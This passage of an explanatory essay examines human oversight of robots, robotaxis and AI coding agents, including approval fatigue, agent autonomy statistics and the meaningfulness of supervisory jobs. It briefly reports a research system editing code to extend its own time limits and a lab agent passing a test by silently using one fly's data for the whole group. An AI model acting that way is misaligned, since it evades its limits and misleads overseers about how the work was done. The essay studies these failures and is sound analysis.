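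These two examples correspond to robots that need help 4% and 2% of the time, the two figures reported for the Manila robots. The company's own figure leads to 50, which is also the reported maximum for one operator, but this may be a coincidence. The result is very different if the percentages refer to drinks rather than time. A robot that puts out 1,800 drinks a day and fumbles 4% of them needs help 72 times a day. An operator with 50 such robots would get a call every 24 seconds, which is hardly possible for someone who has to put on a headset each time.

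An intervention also takes longer than the repair itself, because an operator who switches to a new robot first has to see which shelf it is at and what has gone wrong. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to deal with the same problem. If finding this out takes a minute and the repair takes another, the fan-out in the first example falls from 25 to 13.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that it assumes only one robot needs help at a time. Real robots drop cans at irregular times, so several can be stopped at once. If the running and repair times in the first example vary randomly (following exponential distributions, the usual assumption in queueing theory), an operator with 25 robots will sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes have six robots stopped. On average about four are stopped, one getting help and three waiting. A robot waits about three and a half minutes for a one-minute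 repair, even though the operator is idle for 12% of the shift. With 12 robots, the average wait falls to about 40 seconds, but the operator is busy less than half the time. If the employer adds robots to fill that idle time, the waits will grow again.

In a shared pool like Waymo's, any free agent with the right certificate can answer a car's request, so the car doesn't have to wait for one particular person who is busy. This smooths out chance clusters of requests, because many unrelated cars are unlikely to need help in the same minute.

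It doesn't help much when the requests have a common cause. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across a city, 600 cars might ask for help at once. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 cars a minute, and the last car would wait more than four minutes, even if every agent was free at the start. You couldn't predict this delay from the average number of requests on an ordinary day. Zoox watches how busy its remote staff are and, when they are overloaded, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis to passengers. Waymo can also bring in more agents, and it reassigns work automatically if a centre fails.

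How much a queue for remote help matters depends on what the machine does while it waits. Leaving a fallen can for ten minutes does no harm. A driverless vehicle that gets no reply is supposed to make itself safe. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull off the motorway. A car that stops in the only open lane may keep its passengers safe but still hold up an ambulance. Motional sends staff out to cars that nobody can help remotely, but there may also be too few of these staff when many cars get stuck at once.

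## Does approving an AI agent's actions amount to supervising it?

A stuck robotaxi sends its question to a worker on duty to answer it, but an AI agent usually sends its questions to the person who gave it the task. Many of these are requests for permission to run a command, delete a file or send a message. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask before doing anything important. This is true only if users can tell from a request what the agent is really doing and keep reading the requests.

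### Where a person can review

In an AI agent, a language model makes the plan and changes it if a step fails, while tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service carry it out. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls the difference between what a person asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misread the goal and plan the wrong thing, or plan the right thing and carry it out badly. For example, Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

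A person can oversee an agent before, during or after a run. Oversight before a run, which Passi and Singh call steering, includes limiting which folders the agent may open, deciding which actions need approval and correcting the plan. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work, approving some of its steps and stopping it if necessary. Post-hoc auditing means using the agent's output and records to reconstruct what it did.

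Passi and Singh observed researchers in a computational biology lab who test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. The researchers disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. The agent had to guess which scientific method to use when the instructions were short, but writing long instructions meant that the researchers did much of the thinking themselves, which made a good result weaker evidence of the agent's ability.

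Checking a task partway through could be quick for someone who knew what to look for. In one task, the agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could look fine even if every label was attached to the wrong video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one.

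Auditing takes longer because there is so much to read. In a separate test, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, a total of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

### One fly in place of the group

In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent got the right answer by the wrong method. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while an LED went on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off. It should have calculated the averages for each fly separately and then averaged them across the group.

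The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the correct ones to pass the test. Only when the researchers went through the agent's steps did they discover that it had picked a single fly with a lot of labelled data and used that fly's speeds to represent all the others. By chance, this fly moved at about the group's average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

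Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second. The average is 5, so an agent that uses only the third fly gets the right answer, but if it uses only the fifth fly next time, its answer will be almost twice the true figure. Data from a single fly also can't show how much the flies differ, which scientists need to know before they can trust an average.

Approval requests would probably not have prevented this error. Opening a data file, running a script and saving a table are harmless actions. To object, a person would have had to read the script closely enough to notice that it left out most of the flies. Requests work better for actions that are visibly dangerous, such as deleting a folder or sending money.

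Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observation (seeing and interpreting its actions), control (the power to limit and direct it), and intervention before an error does serious damage. A person can't intervene well without the other three. Ryo's team knew how to analyse the data and had records of the agent's work, while someone with only an "approve" button may lack both the knowledge and the records. Passi and Singh observe that companies often provide the button first, because it is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

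This laboratory's job is to look for faults in agents, so we can't use its experience to estimate how common such faults are or how carefully most people check. But its experience does show that a person could approve every step of a task and still not know how the agent did it.

### Approval fatigue

When requests are frequent, people may also gradually go from reviewing them carefully to approving them out of habit, which is called approval fatigue. Each request interrupts their work, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. Someone who has approved fifty safe commands can reasonably expect the next one to be safe too, and is tempted to approve it unread.

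Writers on the subject often cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses it alongside Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. However, the figure appears to come from a separate Anthropic engineering post introducing "auto mode", a way to skip permission requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the same post on approval fatigue. Anthropic was presenting an alternative to constant requests, so it had a reason to emphasize how rarely people refuse them.

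A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm. One user reads them all and refuses the 20 harmful ones, plus 50 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. Another refuses 70 at random and stops only one or two of the harmful ones. Both approve 93%. To measure approval fatigue, Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful requests people approved, and whether that share grew as they reviewed more requests.

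### Letting the agent run

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. In the February study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users had moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). But they also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does after each instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

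One interpretation is that people become careless and stop checking after seeing the agent succeed many times, as people did with reliable automation in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator. The longest one in a thousand turns also grew, from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 by January 2026, so an early mistake has more time to spread.

The other interpretation is that experienced users direct their supervision better. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes such users leaving the agent alone for longer but stepping in when something looks unusual. They may have learned which moments matter and stopped giving attention to harmless requests.

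The rise in interruptions is some evidence for this second view, because a person who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to interrupt. But part of the rise may come from the change in settings. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

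The growth in auto-approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that some users may have been changing this to suit their preferences. People who have used an agent 750 times also probably liked it from the start.

Neither figure shows whether people interrupted at the right moments, or what they missed when they didn't. This may not matter much for most turns, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the person can check the result straight away. It matters more when an agent works for 45 minutes and changes dozens of files.

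### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's employees use agents so heavily that they could not read everything the agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) drew on employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews, and found that by August the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

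The researchers estimated how long it would take to read a week's output from an employee's agents. They counted each token, the small unit of text a language model produces, as three-quarters of a word and assumed people read 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
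| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading would get through about 9% of what the agents had written. Nobody needs to read all of it. Software can test some of the code, and a manager doesn't read every draft an employee writes. But engineers have to choose what to check, and they will miss errors where they don't expect any.

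*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. People were apparently exceeding their fan-out, the number of agents they could keep busy. The company loses some output as a result, although Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting is mostly harmless for safety, because a waiting agent can't delete anything, but someone with six idle agents may approve their requests too quickly.

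It is also hard to know which agent's request to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who make as much fuss over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. That saves time, but a serious request may wait if the sorting agent ranks it too low.

Employees also spend more of their sessions managing agents. This "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards and having agents review each other's work, rose from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The measure is rough because it counts sessions rather than hours and relies on a program that classified 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary.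 Still, much of this work is closer to steering agents than to approving their individual actions.

The company began hiring fewer beginners, although the total number of technical jobs kept growing. Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, which people also need to oversee agents.

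Hiring may also have fallen outside Anthropic. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. But these companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may have adopted AI more eagerly than most.

A study of Anthropic by its own researchers has limits. The company sells the agents and published only summary figures, so outsiders can't check the results. It also tripled in size within a year, which could have changed its hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, so other workplaces may not adopt agents in the same way. The finding that staff can't keep up with their agents is not very flattering, which makes it a little more believable, but a company that sells automation also benefits if customers think human attention is what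 slows them down.

Most of the study's figures measure how much agents produce and how long they wait, and provide little evidence of how many of their errors people catch. The most relevant comparison is between code that agents wrote and code that the same employees wrote by hand, in the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates within 90 days.

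### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Because agents improvise, nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge what an agent does while it works. This person needs to concentrate, follow the agent's actions and understand the task. But the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished, and the agent produces information faster than they can take it in. Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point about lost practice, and conclude that the more people rely on agents, the less able they become to oversee them.

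They add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's reactions to train their models. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident, and a developer treats their approval as a sign of success, the model will learn to write confident-sounding plans, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Those plans will be even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument combines fading attention with loss of skill, which are different kinds of decline. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, as Mackworth's observers did, but a person who has lost a skill may need months of practice to regain it. There is good evidence that attention fades during long periods of monitoring, but much weaker evidence that people lose skills by overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model,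 but writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. The colonoscopy studies provide more direct evidence, but their results conflict.

For now, Mitchell and colleagues' account of the training loop is a plausible prediction, and they call for more empirical research on how people's abilities decline. A proper test would measure how many planted errors people catch before and after several months of working with agents, and compare their results with those of similar people who did not use agents.

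They also respond to several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code did change how they supervised it, though we don't know whether their supervision improved.

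Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they note that an explanation can be wrong or give a person false confidence, and that a better screen won't help someone who is worn out after hours of approvals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes shortcuts that developers already rely on when they oversee coding agents. Two that Mitchell and colleagues mention are trusting an agent's plan as a guide to what it will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The second shortcut misses errors like the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

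A third objection is that developers will align AI systems so well that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment yet, and that the agents people use now need oversight. But even imperfect agents can weaken the argument if they improve fast enough to make up for weaker oversight.

### Twice as many changes, no more reversals

A software company's records offer some evidence of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised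 their output by a factor of about 1.5. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

Human review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
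| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

In total, the number of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number that received a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds. Apparently, each reviewer wrote about as many comments as before and handled the extra work mainly by approving changes without comment. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but reviewers with twice as many changes to review probably read some of them less carefully.

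If human review had been preventing a lot of bad code, this should have led to more problems. Instead, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. AI-written code received about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size, so reviewers were not simply approving it.

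This is the best evidence here against a pessimistic view of agents, because it comes from real work over many months. The AI-written code may have been good enough to need less checking, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch. The old human reviews may also not have been catching many serious errors.

However, He and colleagues warn that their measures of quality are coarse. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem it caused, so the measures don't count security holes that nobody has found, or code that works but will be hard to maintain in five years. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, where AI helped most. Its experience makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but it can't rule out damage that builds up slowly in code that fewer people have read.

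## Is watching a machine meaningful work?

A person may supervise a machine well and still have a job that offers nothing but pay. Philosophers call work meaningful if it also provides goods such as purpose, skill and recognition. Mortimer's *What Makes Work Meaningful?* cites a study in which American workers would on average have given up as much as 23% of their future lifetime earnings for work that was always meaningful.

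### Feeling that work matters, and being right

Psychologists usually measure meaning by asking people how meaningful their work feels. Mortimer argues that this misses what people are looking for. Suppose someone offers you a job of pointless drudgery, along with a pill that makes it feel deeply meaningful. You could be certain the pill would work and still reasonably choose another job. Zookeepers who love their work explain why by saying that it helps conservation. If they learned that it harmed conservation, they would surely agree that they had been wrong about its meaning.

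Overseers can make the same mistake. The hypothetical hiring manager in the first section receives an AI system's scores only after the system has sent the rejections, so she can't protect any applicant. If she believes she can, her job may feel meaningful until somebody explains the system to her. Her employer could get her to rate her work as more meaningful on a staff survey by telling her how vital she is, without giving her any more power to help applicants.

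Many philosophers look instead for meaning in the work itself, for example in the freedom it allows or the good it does. Mortimer thinks this leaves something out too. A mathematician may want a theorem to be proved but also want to be the one who proves it, and automation can satisfy the first wish while frustrating the second. Mortimer proposes that people's commitments give them special reasons to do certain work, and that these reasons make it meaningful. If so, someone in a control room who is committed to a craft has lost it to the machine, while a colleague committed to keeping people safe may have lost much less.

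### The goods of work

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog identify four goods besides wages: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. Excellence covers both developing a skill and accomplishing something with it. A job can provide some of these goods without the others. A gravedigger who works alone may know her work is useful to society but have no community, recognition or sense of excellence. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had all three but contributed little or nothing to society.

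*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* uses a similar list from Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, who examined how robots affect meaningful work. Their five goods are pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising and developing skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. They considered each good in turn and concluded that robots can make a job much less or much more meaningful.

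The same technology can have opposite effects on different jobs in the same building. Some warehouses use a voice system that tells workers where to walk and which item to pick up. The pickers have less chance to use their judgment or develop a skill, but their team leaders get help with decisions and can spend more time coaching. An average across the warehouse would hide both changes.

Gheaus and Herzog do not say which combination of goods is enough to make work meaningful, so an assessment of a supervisory job has to consider each good separately. The fairest comparison is with the job the same person did before.

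### From the cab to the control room

Computerised cranes now unload container ships at the port of Rotterdam, and operators no longer physically work them, according to Tilburg University's *More robots, more work*. The interview describes the jobs that remain when a company can't fully automate a process as "leftover" jobs, in which people have no autonomy and work under high pressure.

A crane operator who lifted containers from a cab for fifteen years might now watch four automatic cranes on screens in a control room. She can stop any of them, and when one gets stuck, she moves it with a joystick.

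A crane operator who moves to supervising automated cranes still has a purpose. The port still brings in goods that people need, and she also protects the workers on the quay when a crane mishandles a load. Automation can even strengthen her purpose by letting her protect more people, but it weakens that purpose if she can't tell what her presence adds.

Her skills change more. In the cab, she learned to steady a heavy container swinging in the wind. In the control room, she might learn to tell from a camera whether a crane has stopped because of a jammed lock or a faulty sensor. That takes knowledge, and her years in the cab will help. But if the software solves every problem except those that need a restart, she will only have to press a button.

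She also has less autonomy, because the cranes set the pace and she can't leave the screens. The port could give some of it back by letting her decide when to take a crane out of service or how cautiously it should move in high winds. This would help but might not be enough, since the tutors Faas and colleagues followed found their oversight mostly autonomous but disliked how repetitive it was.

Her relations with colleagues may improve, because a crane cab is lonely and a control room may have other people in it. But if the port needs only one person to watch all the cranes, she will be alone again and further from the dockers.

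Recognition for skill is harder to keep. Dockers could see which crane operators set a container down gently and which ones banged it. In the control room, as in an automated cockpit, careful and careless overseers usually get the same result, and people credit the cranes for a smooth shift.

### The achievement gap

The operator may also have lost the chance to achieve something. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) examines an argument by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that automation can create "achievement gaps", where a machine does what would have earned a person credit. Their opening example is Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in 2016, and when he retired in 2019, he said that even becoming the number one player would no longer put him at the top.

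On Danaher and Nyholm's account, the size of an achievement depends on four things:

- the value of the result;
- how far the person caused it by something other than luck;
- what the person put into it, such as effort, time or years of training;
- how freely they chose to do it.

A lottery winner does badly on the second, because buying the ticket helped cause the win but only luck made that ticket win. The four have to be weighed together, so someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, even though they did not choose to run.

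Automation mainly affects the first three. The crane operator no longer causes each container to land where it should, and she puts less effort into each lift. What she produces may also be worth less. Danaher and Nyholm compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew. The crew is necessary for the concert, but the music is the most valuable part of the evening.

On this account, effort adds to an achievement only if it isn't arbitrary. Wearing heavy boots makes a marathon harder, for example, but the extra effort doesn't add to the achievement. The operator may find watching exhausting and put as much effort into it as she put into her old work, but that effort would also be arbitrary if a cheap sensor could catch the same faults more reliably.

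Danaher and Nyholm make a partial exception for supervisors, but their example is a team of engineers who design a car and give the plans to machines that build it. In Sheridan's terms, these engineers plan and instruct, while the crane operator mostly monitors. Even people who plan can lose some of their claim to the result. AlphaGo's designers, for example, built the program and supervised its use, but they did not work out its winning moves.

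Critics have questioned how much the argument proves. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* agrees that automation threatens achievement, but argues that the further claim about "gaps" is less worrying because it rests on ambiguous concepts. Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that gaps may appear from the strong claim that automation may leave people with fewer chances of achievement overall.

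The crane operator's story supports only the weak version. To support the strong version, Danaher and Nyholm would have to count the new chances for achievement, including those of the engineers who made the cranes work, as well as the lost ones. But even an overall gain might not help the operator, because the new achievements could all belong to other people.

### Managing the machine or minding it

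How much meaning a crane operator loses from her work when a port automates depends on which job the port gives her. Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, distinguish three ways of using AI at work. It can replace some of her tasks, so that the cranes do the routine lifts and she keeps the awkward ones. It can amplify what she does, for example by predicting how a load will swing. Or it can take over the lifting and leave her "tending the machine".

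Bankins and Formosa divide tending a machine into managing and minding. A person who manages the machine handles unusual cases, trains other staff, explains what the system is doing and coordinates it with the rest of the organisation. A person who minds it does narrow, repetitive tasks such as checking whether it has labelled images correctly. Bankins and Formosa expect managing to widen a person's skills and minding to shrink them, though their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure either effect.

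Real jobs often mix managing and minding. The Manila operators come close to managing when they report recurring faults to engineers, and close to minding when they check that every robot is running. An overseer can also choose how to divide the same task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts who checked an AI system's grading found it frustrating to go through every test and preferred approaches such as making sure that borderline cases were fair.

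Managing an automated system can also feel less meaningful than operating the machine. Bankins and Formosa describe metro drivers whose employer introduced driverless trains and moved them into managing the system. They had wider administrative duties but were no longer directly responsible for passengers' safety, and they found the work less significant overall. A manager may affect far more passengers, but at a greater distance than a driver, who can think of the people in the carriages behind her.

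The better jobs may also go to only a few people. Bankins and Formosa warn that skilled, well-paid workers tend to get the benefits of AI while others get the fragmented work. If a port trained one operator in ten to manage the cranes and set the other nine to watch screens, it could truthfully say that automation had created more interesting jobs, even though most of its operators didn't get one.

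### Is a quiet shift an achievement?

On most shifts, no crane will develop a dangerous fault, so nobody would be hurt even if the operator stayed at home. It is therefore unclear what she achieves on those shifts.

We could judge her whole career instead. Suppose a dangerous fault arises on one shift in 200, and she stops four out of five. If she works 220 shifts a year for 20 years, she will meet about 22 faults and stop about 18. That is a considerable achievement, even though more than 99% of her shifts pass without a dangerous fault.

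This works less well as the cranes improve. If a fault arises only once in 4,400 shifts, an operator can expect to meet one in her career. About 45% of operators with the same ability would retire without ever stopping a fault. If an achievement requires an actual rescue, whether each of these equally good operators achieved anything would depend on luck.

It is more reasonable to say that they all achieved the same thing, which was to guard the quay. The people below were safer because someone capable was watching, just as a family benefits from insurance in a year when the house doesn't burn down. This fits Danaher and Nyholm's account, in which even a neutral result can be an achievement if it shows some excellence in the person, as Lee's victories at Go did.

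But the operator guards the quay only if she would have acted in time if a fault had occurred. If she had stopped looking at the screens, the shift would have been just as quiet, but she would have protected nobody. As with the zookeepers, the meaning of her work depends on a fact she could be wrong about. After years without a fault, she may not know whether she would still catch one.

An achievement that nobody can detect may be real, but it is a poor source of recognition or self-esteem. Planting test faults could help, because the operator and her employer would see what she catches, and she would have a reason to be proud of a month without incidents.

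As the crane improves, the number of accidents she prevents over a career still falls, from about 18 to less than one. So an employer who keeps making the cranes safer can't keep telling her that her job is as important as ever. But just as a good firefighter doesn't hope for more fires, the drop is not a reason to keep the old cranes.

### What lifeguards have

People already admire some of those who watch for rare events. A night nurse listens for a change in a patient's breathing, and an air traffic controller watches for aircraft that are getting too close to each other. A lifeguard may go for weeks without a rescue, but few people would say she had wasted her time.

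According to research that Bankins and Formosa draw on, a job can be significant because it prevents harm as well as because it produces benefits, and people feel its significance more if they have contact with those they help. Many people want to spend some of their time doing good for others. *Good Work*, a philosophical paper on social contribution, suggests that this may be enough to make a job a genuine good in life, provided the job is otherwise not bad and the person cares about making the contribution.

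The admiration for lifeguards can't be for the watching alone, because a security guard who looks at camera feeds all night needs the same vigilance and gets much less esteem. Some of this difference may be snobbery. Gheaus and Herzog point out that unskilled work such as collecting rubbish is often the most necessary for keeping society running, so low esteem does not show that a job is unimportant. But the jobs themselves also differ, as a comparison with some of the overseers in earlier sections shows.

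| Who is watching | What they can do | What they see of the people affected | Whether they learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeguard | Warn swimmers, close the water, attempt a rescue | The swimmers, all day | Usually at once |
| Night nurse | Treat the patient or call a doctor | The patients, on every round | Often by morning |
| Robotaxi agent | Answer a question or suggest a path, which the car may reject | The scene around one car, for a few seconds | Perhaps not, since the next request may come from another city |
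| Shop-robot operator in Manila | Take over the robot's arm | A shelf of drinks, with the shoppers in another country | Yes, for a can they have picked up |
| University tutor | Write feedback that the lecturer may not use | Anonymised conversations | Rarely |

The lifeguard and the nurse have the power to act, and they know what will happen if they fail. They have also trained for emergencies, and the public has a rough idea of what they do. Robotaxi agents are trained too, and a wrong answer from one can put a child in danger, as the school bus case in Austin showed. But an agent who answers a question in seconds and moves on to another car may never find out that the answer mattered. The Manila operator has more direct control than a robotaxi agent, but much less is at stake.

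People admired for keeping watch also do other work. A controller gives instructions throughout the shift, a nurse gives medicine and comfort, and a lifeguard calls swimmers back before they get into trouble. The lifeguard also isn't backing up a machine designed to prevent drownings. The comparison therefore shows that watching can be part of meaningful work, but not that watching alone is enough to make work meaningful.

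Someone who defends a particular supervisory job would have to show that the overseer reduces harm, can act on what she notices and finds out what happened afterwards. The crane operator's job could meet all three conditions. She can stop a crane at once, and the port could give her a view of the quay and tell her how each incident ended. Automation doesn't prevent the port from training her properly or thanking her.

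To show that supervision is bad work by its nature, a critic has to show more than that many such jobs are bad. The jobs would have to lack certain goods because a machine does the main task, not because the employer designed the rest of the job badly. The tutors' case is partly a design failure. They still doubted whether their corrections mattered after Faas and colleagues improved their screens. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a closed loop from the corrections to the assistant's behaviour and to the students it affected. A university could close that loop by using the corrections regularly and showing the tutors the results, without giving them their old task back.

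### Was the old job any better?

A comparison with the old job is only fair if it includes the dull and dangerous parts, which companies that use robots emphasize. According to *Care Ethics and the Future of Work*, Walmart says in its press releases that a robot called Freddy has given its staff "less drudgery" and more satisfying jobs.

Danger is the stronger reason to move the operators indoors. Gheaus and Herzog treat protection from the worst harms of work, such as serious health risks, as the least controversial demand of justice in this area. If operators regularly died in falls from their cabs, the port should move them indoors even if they found the new job less meaningful. Bankins and Formosa also accept that other benefits can outweigh a loss of meaning, and that some workers would choose more money or leisure over a more meaningful job. The company would have to show that the old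 work was dangerous and that the new job removes the danger without adding another.

Companies that justify automation by saying the work is dull would have to show that the machine takes the tasks people dislike. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this, finding that AI may be disproportionately able to do tasks that workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency. Employers might still choose to leave those tasks to people.

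A comparison of the old job with the new one also has to include how dull the new one is. Suppose a crane operator used to spend six hours a day on routine lifts and two on difficult ones that she enjoyed. If automated cranes take over all the lifts and she watches screens for eight hours instead, she loses the two hours she enjoyed and is still bored for the other six. She would gain if the cranes took over only the routine lifts, but that would replace part of her job rather than make her a supervisor.

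### Looking for meaning elsewhere

Perhaps people expect too much of their jobs. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes a common reply that people can find the goods of work in other, often better, activities. Knell and Rüther (2023) defend a cautious version of this reply, arguing that a life without paid work loses some sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

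Anyone who gives this reply has to say what would replace the job. According to *The Philosophy of Work*, a good job now produces goods and services that people need, and gives the worker an income, company and a sense of significance. Machines might produce the goods and services, a state could provide the income, and clubs, families and voluntary work might provide the company and significance. Danaher and Nyholm also worry about achievement, since machines can outdo people at their hobbies too. That may matter less than they fear. Being outdone mattered to Lee because he wanted to be the best, but plenty of people enjoy running although a car would get them there sooner.

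Gheaus and Herzog raise the more practical difficulty of time. Becoming excellent at something takes years of sustained effort, and a person with a full-time job and a family has few hours left for it. They therefore think most people who want excellence have to find it at work.

The difficulty is especially serious for overseers. Most of these arguments are about people whom machines have freed from work, but an overseer still has to be there for the whole shift. The crane operator can't practise the violin while she watches if the port is relying on her to notice a fault. To use this reply, her employer would have to show that automation gives her more free time without cutting her income. She might be able to find elsewhere what she used to get from working in the cab if the port halved her hours at the same pay, but not if it kept her hours the same and gave her four more cranes to watch.

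## What do people who supervise machines say about the work?

Most of the evidence on how people experience this work comes from wider groups, such as factory workers in industries that use robots, or office staff who spend part of the week checking what an AI tool has written. Many of these people do not supervise machines. Oversight was a defined part of the job for the tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed, but there were only eight of them.

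### Robots and work in 20 countries

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) has the strongest design of the studies and covers about 26,000 workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries. It compares their survey answers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with the four-year growth in the number of robots per 10,000 workers in each person's industry and country.

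Workers rated how often their job gave them the feeling of work well done and of doing useful work, from "never" to "always". The researchers combined the two answers into a score for meaningfulness. The autonomy score is based on whether workers said they could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. Both scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The meaningfulness score measures how meaningful work feels, which Mortimer would distinguish from how meaningful it is.

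A simple comparison could mislead, because an industry in trouble might buy robots and also treat its staff worse. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's robot growth from the growth in the same industry in the other countries, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure. This removes the effect of troubles in one country, but not the effect of troubles an industry had across Europe.

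According to the paper, doubling the growth in robots lowered meaningfulness by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. Those effects are small, but the researchers estimate larger ones for a bigger increase in robots. In 2020 the food and drink industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry had 629. If food and drink reached the car industry's level, they estimate that meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. The published version, *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (2024), has the same figures.

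The larger figures are probably too high. The researchers got them by multiplying the effect of a 100% increase by 7.5, as if each extra robot reduced meaningfulness by the same amount. But their model uses a scale close to a logarithmic one, on which going from 10 robots to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. On that scale, their estimate implies that meaningfulness would fall by about one point, which is 2%, or a tenth of a standard deviation. In industries that were not adding robots, people whose jobs involved repetitive hand or arm movements scored 0.7 points lower than others. So robots seem to make work feel slightly less meaningful, about as much as a repetitive task does.

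### Did supervisors fare better?

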